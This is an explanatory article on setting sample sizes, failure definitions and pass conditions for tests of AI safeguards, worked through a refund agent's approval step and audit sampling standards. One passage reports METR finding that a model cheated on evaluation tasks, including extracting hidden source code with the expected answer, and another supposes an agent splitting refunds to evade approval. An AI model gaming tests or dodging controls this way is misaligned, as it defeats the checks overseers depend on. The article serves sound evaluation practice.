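# Fixing sample sizes and pass conditions in advance for tests of AI controls

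## What a test of an AI control is and what decides its verdict

A control is a safeguard on an AI system, or on its use, whose purpose is to prevent or catch a particular unwanted event. A content filter that stops a chatbot from handing out instructions for a nerve agent is a control. So is an access limit that lets a coding assistant read a customer database but not change it, and so is a rule that a person must approve a payment before the software sends it. Auditors and security engineers used the word this way long before language models. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, carries the usage over to AI systems, agents among them. ("AI control" is also the name of a research programme on safeguards that should hold even when the model works against them.)

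A control test examines a sample of cases to decide whether a control works well enough. Auditors routinely run such tests on ordinary business controls. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, reviewed how seven large firms do this. Its 2023 report, *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, defines a test of controls as a procedure for evaluating their "operating effectiveness". The word "operating" matters because a company can have an excellent written approval policy but use software that doesn't enforce it, which only an examination of actual cases will reveal.

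Suppose a retailer uses a customer-service agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools as well as talk. The agent chats with customers, decides on refunds and pays them through the company's payment system. Its instructions are to send any refund above $500 to a member of staff and wait for approval before paying. The approval step is the control, and the unwanted event is a refund above $500 paid without approval. Last quarter, the agent paid 4,000 refunds above $500. The company must now show a reviewer that the approval step works. The reviewer is the person or body that carries out or checks the test and gives the verdict.

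There is some reason to doubt that it does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across 14 leading models tested on a customer-service benchmark. It also reports that most agents cannot tell which tasks they will get right and which they will get wrong, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the agent to notice when it should stop and ask. Neither finding measures skipped approvals, and benchmark results may not carry over to a real shop, but together they make it hard to accept the retailer's claim without testing it.

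### From the population to the verdict

Auditors who use sampling follow International Standard on Auditing 530. National regulators issue their own editions, including the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) and the Irish regulator IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). Both use the same definitions. The standard covers audits of financial statements, but it also fits the refund case, since one of its illustrations is a check that somebody authorised a payment.

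The test starts with a population, the full set of cases the reviewer wants to draw a conclusion about. For the retailer, this is every refund above $500 that the agent paid last quarter. The reviewer has to take the list of refunds from the payment system. A list taken from the approval log would contain only approved refunds, because those that skipped approval never entered the log. ISA 530 requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete, which guards against this sort of mistake.

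The reviewer draws a sample of 25 refunds from the population. Every refund should have a chance of being selected, and the safest way to ensure this is to use a random number generator. Picking items by hand without any system, which auditors call haphazard selection, carries more risk of bias. The FRC found that some audit teams had recorded their selection as "Random" when they had picked items haphazardly.

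Next a scorer, who may be a person, a program or another model, labels each case as a success or a failure. For the refunds, the scorer looks for an approval from an authorised member of staff, time-stamped before the payment. A refund without one is a failure, which auditors call a "deviation". Some cases will fit neither label, and ISA 530 gives rules for two kinds. If a case does not apply, such as a refund that the company cancelled before any money moved, the reviewer draws a replacement. If the reviewer cannot check a case because the record is lost and no suitable alternative check exists, it counts as a failure. Without that second rule, bad record-keeping would make a company look better.

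Then the reviewer counts the failures. Under ISA 530, an auditor must also investigate the cause of each one, and may treat a failure as an anomaly only after extra work has shown, with a high degree of certainty, that it is unrepresentative. The standard calls such circumstances "extremely rare". A count also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is, so an unapproved refund of $510 adds as much to it as one of $40,000. The researchers at Princeton University object to ordinary accuracy scores for the same reason, because they treat every failure as equivalent. Auditors can address this by dividing the population into groups, for instance by value, and drawing a separate conclusion about each.

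The pass condition is the full rule that turns scored cases into a verdict on the control. It defines what counts as a failure and sets the acceptance number, which is the largest number of failures the reviewer will allow. Suppose the scorer finds one unapproved refund among the 25. The control fails if the acceptance number is zero and passes if it is one. Most of the firms in the FRC's review plan for zero failures. Two of them let their teams plan for one when a control operates many times a day, and the sample then grows from 25 items to 40.

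### Existing records and constructed cases

So far the reviewer has worked from records of what the agent did with real customers. Records are valuable because they contain the cases that matter, in the proportions in which they occur, but they only cover what customers happened to try. If nobody last quarter told the agent that a manager had already agreed to the refund over the phone, the reviewer can't learn from the records how the agent handles that claim. Records may also describe an agent that has since changed. If the retailer switched to a newer model halfway through the quarter, the 4,000 refunds come from two different agents, and the reviewer may care about only one of them.

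The other way is to construct cases for the test. Someone writes a set of refund requests, runs them against a copy of the agent connected to a dummy payment system, and checks whether the agent paid before it had approval. This works before launch, when there are no records, and it can cover situations that are rare in real use. However, the result describes only the requests in that set. If the agent skips approval in 12% of cases where a customer lies about a manager's consent, its failure rate across the shop's ordinary refunds could be far lower.

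Chance also affects constructed tests because an agent can respond differently each time it receives the same request, whereas a refund already recorded in the payment system will not change. The researchers at Princeton University report that the same agent, on the same task under the same conditions, frequently produces different outcomes, so they ran each task five times. A plan for a constructed test therefore has to state how many cases there are, how many times each one runs, and how the scorer treats a request that the agent handled properly on four runs and badly on the fifth.

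Their study also gives an example of scoring by a model. A language model read the full record of each run, checked it against constraints the researchers had set in advance (correct amounts, a check of the customer's identity, no unauthorised changes), quoted the passage that showed a violation and rated its severity. A reviewer could score the refund agent in much the same way, adding approval before payment as a constraint.

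### Why a clean sample can come from a bad control

The failure rate is the share of all relevant cases in which the control fails. If the agent skipped approval for 200 of the 4,000 refunds, the failure rate is 5%, but the reviewer knows only the observed rate, which is the share of failures in the sample. With a sample of 25 refunds, the observed rate can be 0%, 4%, 8% and so on, but it cannot be exactly 5%. Sampling error is the difference between the observed rate and the true rate that arises from chance in which cases are sampled. Under ISA 530, the observed rate in a test of controls serves as the projected rate for the whole population. This is a reasonable best guess, but finding no failures in 25 refunds does not prove that the control worked for the other 3,975.

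If 5% of large refunds lack proper approval, each refund drawn has a 95% chance of being properly approved. The chance that all 25 are is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%. So if the acceptance number is zero, a retailer that let 200 large refunds through without approval passes the test more than one time in four.

Such a pass is a mistake, called a false pass, if the control's failure rate is at or above the tolerable failure rate set by the reviewer. Here, a tolerable rate of 5% would make it a false pass. A test can also produce a false fail, by failing a control whose failure rate is acceptable. Suppose the agent skipped approval for only 40 of the 4,000 refunds, a rate of 1% that everyone involved regards as acceptably low. A sample of 25 refunds still has about a 22% chance of including at least one failure, which is enough to fail the control. ISA 530 covers both errors, but says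 the auditor is "primarily concerned" with the false pass because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion, while a false fail usually leads to extra work.

With 25 refunds and no failures allowed, the reviewer would fail a control with a 5% failure rate in about 72% of draws. A pass therefore gives a confidence level of about 72% that the failure rate is below 5%. Auditors usually want more confidence than that when the result matters a lot. The FRC used 90% when it compared the firms' samples for tests of controls.

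The calculation behind the 72% assumes a failure rate of 5% and works out how often a sample would look clean. It does not include how likely this retailer was to have a bad control in the first place, and without that nobody can turn the 72% into a probability that the control is sound. The FRC's own explanation encourages readers to treat it as one. According to the review, auditors take a 95% confidence level to mean a 95% probability that the balance under test is free of material misstatement, which this kind of calculation does not give them.

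For the refund agent, a reviewer might reasonably skip sampling. If the payment and approval records are both electronic, a program can match all 4,000 in seconds, which eliminates sampling error for that quarter. The reviewer could still reach a wrong conclusion for other reasons, which ISA 530 calls non-sampling risk. For example, a program that accepts approvals time-stamped after the payment will make that mistake on every refund approved late. Sampling is needed again if a person has to read the conversations to score them, and it is unavoidable with constructed cases because the number of possible requests is unlimited.

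### Who runs these tests, and under what guidance

Developers test controls before they release a system. Companies that deploy the system test them again, often through internal auditors, and may bring in an outside auditor or specialist evaluator whose findings customers trust more. Regulators sometimes run tests themselves but more often require others to. Government AI institutes mostly test the leading laboratories' models, but they have recently begun writing guidance for everyone else.

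ISA 530 is the oldest of the relevant texts and the most exact about procedure, but it contains no numbers for the decisions that matter most. The auditor sets the tolerable rate. The sample must be large enough to bring sampling risk down to "an acceptably low level", and the auditor may get there by formula or by professional judgement. The FRC found that, for a control that operates many times a day and with zero failures planned, firms' samples ran from 10 items to 60, though they seldom used either extreme. A control that fails one time in twenty would come through clean about 60% of the time with 10 items and about 5% of the time with 60. (How to choose the number is a subject of its own.)

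*Statement 27* of the Australian government's AI standard is the official AI rule closest to the refund case. It requires agencies to test a system against "pre-defined metrics", have people verify the test design, and carry out "controllability testing" to verify human oversight and control. Its criteria don't specify a failure rate or sample size.

The main US text is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a model on standard sets of tasks and scores it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for developers, deployers and third-party evaluators, and NIST took comments until the end of March. The draft's practices cover defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, which includes stating statistical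 uncertainty and suitably qualifying claims. The draft is mostly about how well a model can do a task, whereas a reviewer of the refund agent wants to know how often the agent does something it must not do. A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), may suit that reviewer better. It sets out a four-stage method organisations can use to build tests for their own systems, including agents. Its comment period closed on 6 October.

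The most recent international guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It published a first list of agreed practices in February, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and a fuller document for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice*, in July. The network advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything, and to define precisely what they mean to measure. Where possible, they should choose the number of test items by power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size. They should also check automated scoring against human judgement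 on a representative sample and report results with their uncertainty. The network also calls it best practice to preregister a test, which means settling the plan before collecting the data.

All of that would help the retailer's reviewer, but the network excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results from the document's scope. The refund test involves all three, because it tests a safeguard on an agent and its results have to be interpreted. The network does add that many of its practices also apply to agents. The reviewer can use those practices and the auditors' rules on populations and missing records, but none of these texts specifies how many unapproved refunds are too many.

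## How two reviewers of the same control reach opposite verdicts

Suppose the retailer's only instruction is "Test a sample of large refunds; approval should generally be obtained." The reviewer still has to decide how many refunds to draw, whether a refund of exactly $500 is large, whether an approval counts if it arrives after the money has been sent, how to treat a missing record, and how many failures "generally" allows. Two reviewers working separately could each make sensible decisions on these points and still reach opposite verdicts on the same control.

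### Same control, different sample sizes

Suppose the agent skipped approval for 120 of last quarter's 4,000 large refunds, a failure rate of 3%. Neither reviewer knows this. Both read the instruction strictly, so each will fail the control if they find even one unapproved refund, but one samples 25 refunds and the other 100.

The first reviewer passes the control about 47% of the time (0.97 to the power of 25), and the second about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). If they draw their samples independently, they disagree in about 47% of pairs. The first passes the control while the second fails it in about 44.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in about 2.5%. If the second reviewer instead keeps the first one's 25 refunds and adds 75 more, they still disagree about 42% of the time.

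The retailer never set a tolerable failure rate, so we can't tell which verdict is wrong. If the tolerable rate is 5%, a control that fails 3% of the time is good enough, and the reviewer with 100 refunds wrongly fails it about 95% of the time. If the tolerable rate is 2%, the same control is too weak, and the reviewer with 25 refunds wrongly passes it 47% of the time. The reviewer with more data isn't always right, because a larger sample gives more information but is also much harder to pass when no failures are allowed.

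Suppose both reviewers take "generally" to mean that up to 5% of the sampled refunds may lack approval. The first can then accept one failure in 25 and the second can accept five in 100, which gives the same control an 83% chance of passing with the first reviewer and a 92% chance with the second. So the sample size and the number of failures allowed have to be chosen together. Even if both reviewers agreed to sample 25 refunds and allow no failures, they would still reach opposite verdicts about half the time, because this control has about a 50% chance of passing that test.

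Gaps this wide occur in practice. The UK audit firms' sample sizes range from 10 items to 60. With no failures allowed, the refund control would pass about 74% of the time on a sample of 10 and about 16% of the time on a sample of 60.

### Same records, different readings

Both reviewers now have the same 60 refund records, which removes chance as a reason for them to disagree. Staff approved 53 of the refunds before the agent paid them, approved 2 after payment, and never approved 1. For the other 4, the approval log is missing. The retailer has replaced "generally" with a number, so the control passes if 95% of the refunds comply.

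The reviewers still have to decide how to treat the late approvals and the missing logs, and whether the retailer meant "at least 95%" or "more than 95%".

| Missing logs count as | Late approvals count as | Compliance rate | At least 95% | More than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Failures | 57 of 60, or 95.0% | Pass | Fail |
| Approved | Approved | 59 of 60, or 98.3% | Pass | Pass |
| Excluded | Failures | 53 of 56, or 94.6% | Fail | Fail |
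| Excluded | Approved | 55 of 56, or 98.2% | Pass | Pass |
| Failures | Failures | 53 of 60, or 88.3% | Fail | Fail |
| Failures | Approved | 55 of 60, or 91.7% | Fail | Fail |

Most of these readings have some merit. A manager who approves a refund twenty minutes late has still approved it, and the instruction asks only for approval. But the control is meant to stop the money before it leaves, and here the money had left before the manager approved the refund.

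The four cases with missing logs are harder to classify. The retailer might argue that they should count as passes because its software can't release a large refund without approval, but that assumes what the reviewer is there to find out. Excluding them assumes that they complied at the same rate as the other 56, which is probably too generous because an agent that skips the approval step may leave no log. Counting them as failures matches the auditing standard's rule for records that the reviewer can't check in any other way. This is the safest of the three options for whoever relies on the verdict, though it will sometimes fail a control that worked but was badly documented. The retailer's instruction doesn't specify which option to use.

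The choice between "at least 95%" and "more than 95%" changes the verdict only when the result is exactly 95%. That can happen with 60 refunds, since 57 is 95% of 60. It can't happen with 25, because 24 is 96% and 23 is 92%, so a reviewer who always tests 25 might use either phrase for years without noticing the difference. Rounding can also lead to opposite verdicts. If the control must score at least 95%, a reviewer who rounds 94.6% to the nearest whole percentage will pass it, while a colleague who keeps one decimal place will fail it.

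Collecting more records would not resolve the reviewers' disagreement. If the other refunds that quarter had the same mix of problems, a program that checked all 4,000 would count about 67 failures on the most lenient reading and about 467 on the strictest, with no sampling error in either count.

### Two official reviews of hiring-tool audits

Two public bodies in New York recently reviewed the same documents and reported very different counts. The city's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, comparing how often it selects people from different groups or how highly it scores them. The employer must then publish a summary of the results.

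New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one issue of non-compliance. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues. These figures come from *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the audit report that the Comptroller published in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

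Both bodies looked at the same 32 companies, so an unlucky sample can't explain the difference between their counts. But the counts don't translate into failure rates of 1 in 32 and 17 in 32, because the 17 are potential issues and one company can have several. One company could have an auditor with ties to the tool's vendor, poor data and no public summary, which would make three issues, so the 17 might belong to 17 companies or to six. The Comptroller's staff counted possible violations, which naturally produces a longer list than recording only confirmed ones.

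The Comptroller attributed the city's low count to procedure. As DLA Piper reports it, the department had not used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether a company might be in breach. If this fully explains the gap between the two reviewers, the department made an error, but it did not accept all of the Comptroller's explanation. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and strengthen its reviews of bias audits. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. A full investigation would have shown how much of the gap came from missed violations and how much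 from a looser standard for what to list.

### Twenty-nine answers to one question about football

Researchers have also measured how much careful people's answers differ when they have to fill in a question's gaps themselves. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions in England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

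The researchers compared the teams' answers as odds ratios, which are the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The other nine found no significant link in either direction.

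The 29 teams had to decide which other facts to adjust for, such as a player's position or height, and they used 21 different combinations. Skill, as Silberzahn and colleagues measured it, does not seem to explain the spread in their results. Among the teams with the most statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. The teams also rated one another's methods, and those with higher ratings got much the same results as those with lower ones.

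Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, think the main trouble was a vague question. They went through the emails the teams had exchanged during the project and found that the teams had been answering different questions. One team assumed the question was whether players receive more red cards solely because of their skin tone. Another wanted only to describe who gets red cards, even if a player gets more of them because he is a big defender who tackles hard. Adjusting for position makes sense only for the first team. The two reviewers arguing over late approvals are likewise giving reasonable answers to different questions.

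As support, Kummerfeld and Jones cite a project by van Dongen and colleagues with much narrower questions. One was whether exposure to the drug cetirizine during pregnancy is associated with more birth defects. The teams used very different statistical approaches and still reached similar conclusions. That is encouraging, but those teams included internationally known experts and had simpler data, so we can't credit the agreement to clear wording alone.

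Error may also have contributed to the disagreement in the football study. When Kummerfeld and Jones sorted the 29 teams by how much confidence other teams had in their methods, the top group's estimates were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.51 in the bottom group. Kummerfeld and Jones treat the ratings as a rough measure of expertise. Another possible explanation is that analysts trust methods that resemble their own, and similar methods tend to give similar results.

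One dispute among the analysts shows how hard it can be to tell a reasonable choice from a mistake. Ten teams adjusted for a player's club or league. The data included only the club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards covered whole careers, and players move often. D. Molden, one of the study's co-authors, argued that this made the adjustment a major mistake. The coordinators considered the adjustment defensible and let each team decide whether to keep it.

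A reviewer who counts approvals has far fewer decisions to make than an analyst who models 146,028 pairs of players and referees. Silberzahn and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single case and that nobody yet knew how much results would vary with simpler data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) provides broader evidence from 100 published studies. For each study, at least five independent analysts used the original data to check one claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. This happened for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers don't intervene. The analysts had access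 to the published studies, which may have led some of them towards the original answer and others to look for a different one.

On that evidence, two reviewers of the refund agent should disagree less often than the football analysts did, because an experiment, like a count of approvals, usually leaves fewer choices open. But because of the pass mark, two reviewers with compliance rates of 94.6% and 95.0% can reach opposite verdicts, whereas two teams of football analysts with odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.38 would say they had found the same thing.

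### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose one reviewer passed the refund agent's control on 25 refunds and another failed it on 100. The first reviewer can start by scoring the same 100 refunds. If the two then agree on every refund and on the verdict, their original disagreement came from which refunds they drew and how many. If they still disagree, they can list the refunds they scored differently, check that they applied the same pass mark, and reread the instruction.

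When reviewers disagree because of chance, the remedy is a larger sample, with a number of allowed failures chosen to suit it. The reviewers must also use the same plan. The retailer didn't set a sample size, so one reviewer drew 25 refunds and the other drew 100. Even with a shared plan and a larger sample, some luck remains, and a control whose failure rate is near the limit can pass one careful test and fail the next. Retraining the reviewer who drew a lucky 25 would not help, because that reviewer did nothing wrong.

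If the instruction doesn't settle how to score a refund the reviewers disagreed on, such as one approved late, the wording is at fault and the retailer has to rewrite the pass condition. Both reviewers need to start with the same rule, because rules they write separately in advance may still differ. Silberzahn and colleagues say of their own study that if all 29 teams had registered their plans before seeing the data, the plans would have differed and the estimates would have varied just as much.

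Sometimes the instruction is clear and one reviewer makes a mistake. Suppose the instruction requires approval before payment, the payment system records times in UTC and the approval log uses New York time. A reviewer who forgets to convert them will see an approval at 15:00 and a payment at 18:30 and mark the refund as compliant, although the payment went out at 14:30 in New York, half an hour before the approval. Having a second person independently score some of the same records helps, as does a written procedure that reviewers actually use. Better wording would not have prevented the mistake, and with a larger sample the reviewer would only repeat it on more refunds.

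## Writing a pass condition that can be read only one way

The retailer could have avoided most of the argument over its 60 records by writing a longer instruction. A complete pass condition has about eight parts, and "approval should generally be obtained" leaves nearly all of them open. The table shows a vague and an exact version of each part for the refund agent. The 100 refunds and the 5% limit are placeholders for numbers the retailer still has to choose.

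| Part | Vague version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Approval was not properly obtained | The agent paid, and the log shows no earlier approval by anyone on the list of approvers |
| Unit | Large refunds | All money the agent returned on one order, if the total is above $500 |
| Population and period | Recent refunds | Every such refund in the payment system for the quarter, by payment date in New York time |
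| Draw | A representative sample | 100 refunds picked by a random number generator, with its starting value on file |
| Version and settings | The current agent | The named model version, instructions, tool permissions and payment software |
| Missing and odd cases | Use judgement | A missing log or a late approval is a failure; the reviewer replaces a refund cancelled before payment |
| Comparison | Approval is the norm | Pass if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below 5% |
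| Severe failures | Consider seriousness | Any unapproved refund above $10,000 fails the control, whatever the count |

Researchers who design AI evaluations have drawn up similar lists. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt theirs from international guidelines for clinical trials. They ask evaluators to define the population, how to handle data problems such as missing labels, what to measure on each case, and how to combine the measurements into one number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set nearly the same requirements for attack success rates, which measure how often deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave succeed.

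Both lists end with a number, but a reviewer also needs to know which values pass. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, specifies this in a sample rule for a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The company accepts a named version only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, a figure Zhao calls hypothetical. The rule covers a stated group of customers for a stated period. Zhao treats it as an open research question whether independent assessors would build the same cases and interpret the outcomes the same way, even with a rule this careful.

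### What happened, and to what

The definition of a failure should name something a scorer can look up. If a failure is defined as "the agent paid before an authorised person approved the payment", a scorer can check it with two timestamps and a list of approvers. With "the agent bypassed the approval process", scorers could disagree about whether a payment approved late is a failure.

An exact definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Scorers would agree on every case but learn nothing about safety. The retailer's definition has to follow from the purpose of the control. Approval is meant to come before payment, so a late approval is a failure.

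The unit is the thing the reviewer counts. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 refund conversations, each with 15 messages from the agent, and finds that in ten of them the agent once paid without approval. The agent failed in 5% of conversations but in only 0.33% of its 3,000 messages. A company with a limit of "1% of outputs" could pass or fail the same agent depending on whether it counts messages or conversations as outputs.

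A badly chosen unit can also leave a loophole. If the rule counts single payments above $500, an agent that refunds $900 as two payments of $450 needs no approval and never enters the population. The exact version in the table closes this gap by adding up everything the agent returned on one order. (Assume the retailer checks and finds no split refunds, so that the population is still 4,000.)

Conversations also need a defined start and end. Zhao's conversations begin with a new billing dispute and end with an adequate answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a preset length limit. The rule must also state whether a handover counts as a success, how to classify an unfinished conversation, and what the model carries over from one conversation to the next.

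With constructed cases, the reviewer may run each request several times. Suppose the agent skips approval at random on 5% of runs, and the reviewer runs every request five times. The failure rate is about 5% if the reviewer counts failed runs, but about 23% if the reviewer counts requests with at least one failed run. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing success rates from studies that score a single attempt with those from studies that score the best of many. The 23% matters more to the retailer if a customer can keep asking until the agent skips approval.

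### Which cases, and in what mix

A test built from records takes its mix of cases from them, but someone has to choose the mix for a constructed test, and that choice can affect the result more than the agent's behavior does. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its average would be about 84% if four-fifths of the questions came from the easier set, and about 62% if four-fifths came from the harder one. A refund agent might likewise handle requests about damaged goods well but mishandle requests in which the customer invents a manager's promise, so the pass condition should state how many requests of each kind the test contains.

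Zhao also distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers look for failures to fix, so they favour hard and suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, a reviewer asks whether the system fails rarely enough in real use. A reviewer who applies a 5% limit meant for ordinary refunds to trick requests written for debugging will probably fail a control that works well in the shop. The reviewer has to test on the kind of cases the limit was set for, or reweight the results to match real use.

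### The version and the settings

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model on the same set of tasks from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

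If a buyer's rule had been "the model must score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3", GPT-6 Astra would have both failed and passed it on the same day. In ARC Prize's tests, the model scored 62.7% with one harness at the maximum reasoning setting, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter, at a lower setting. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, it scored 98.6%. Naming the harness in the rule would settle whether the model passed, though perhaps not its exact score, which also varied with the reasoning setting.

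ARC Prize considers both scores valid but says they answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize now intends to report both scores and label each.

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match its own products. The company benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for a control test, since the retailer's reviewer wants to know about the agent that customers deal with. The International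 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to keep scoring criteria and graders the same when they compare models, but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test.

Reports of test scores often omit the conditions that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Different settings may explain part of that, but the missing information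 makes it hard to tell how much.

For the refund agent, the pass condition should name the model version, its written instructions, the tools it can use and the limits on them, and the payment software. A change to any of these can alter how often the agent skips approval. The pass condition should therefore also list the changes that invalidate the verdict, as Zhao recommends, so that nobody cites an old pass as evidence about an agent that has since changed.

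### Cases that don't score cleanly

Benchmarks differ in how they score blank answers and refusals. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives them zero. In its original run, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, and the records do not fully explain why. In a larger run, safety guardrails caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's missing answers, which also scored zero. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on security work, had 6 refusals in 648 runs. The researchers reran those cases and left the refusals out of the score. *ManagerBench* (2025) gives models two options, one of them safe, and counts a refusal to choose as an error.

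The rule for scoring refusals and invalid answers matters more when there are more of them. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reclassified all 233 disputed refusals among its 9,308 runs. The overall harm score fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But one Gemini configuration in ManagerBench gave no valid choice 44.51% of the time, so its result depends heavily on how those answers are scored.

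The retailer needs a separate rule for each kind of awkward case because the causes differ. If the agent refuses to pay a large refund, the customer may be annoyed, but no money has left without approval, so the control hasn't failed. If the dummy payment system crashes during a constructed test, the reviewer should rerun the case, but the rule should limit reruns so that nobody can repeat a case until it passes.

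METR, an organisation that evaluates the most advanced models, met a much larger version of this problem in June while measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes on half its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. On some tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

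METR's standard rule is to mark runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Only the second and third figures would trigger the promise. A sentence in the promise, such as "a run with cheating counts as a failure", would have settled which figure to use.

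Fixing the pass condition in advance would not have made the figure trustworthy, and METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. The result depended heavily on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating it missed would have counted as success. METR had caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Discarding the runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also believes that how prompts and instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

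A pass condition can cover this by including a third outcome. The retailer might write that the test is inconclusive if the reviewer has to discard more than 5% of constructed cases, and that the control stays unapproved until somebody fixes the test.

### Below the limit, or shown to be below it

In METR's case, the result for the company with the 24-hour promise would still have been open to dispute. The estimate of 11.3 hours is under the limit, but the interval around it extends to 40 hours. Almost any pass condition that contains a percentage has the same ambiguity.

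Suppose the limit is 5% and the reviewer finds 3 failures in 100 refunds. The control passes if "below 5%" refers to the observed rate, which is 3%, but fails if it refers to the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 7.6%. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level. If the agent really skipped approval on 7.6% of large refunds, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer failures about 5% of the time.

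Under a third common reading, reviewers fail a control only when the sample gives strong evidence that the failure rate is above the limit, and otherwise report that the results are "consistent with" 5%. The three readings allow very different numbers of failures in 100 refunds.

| Rule | Failures allowed in 100 | Chance of a pass if the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the upper 95% bound is below 5% | 1 | about 4% |
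| Pass if the observed rate is at most 5% | 5 | about 62% |
| Fail only if the lower 95% bound is above 5% | 9 | about 97% |

Under the first rule, the company must show that its control is good enough, while under the last, the reviewer must show that it isn't. The first is usually better for a safeguard on payments because a small sample counts against the company, whereas under the last rule a company could pass easily by testing very little. However, with a sample of 100 refunds, the first rule would also fail a control that skips approval only 1% of the time. This would happen in about 26% of tests, and a larger sample would make it less likely.

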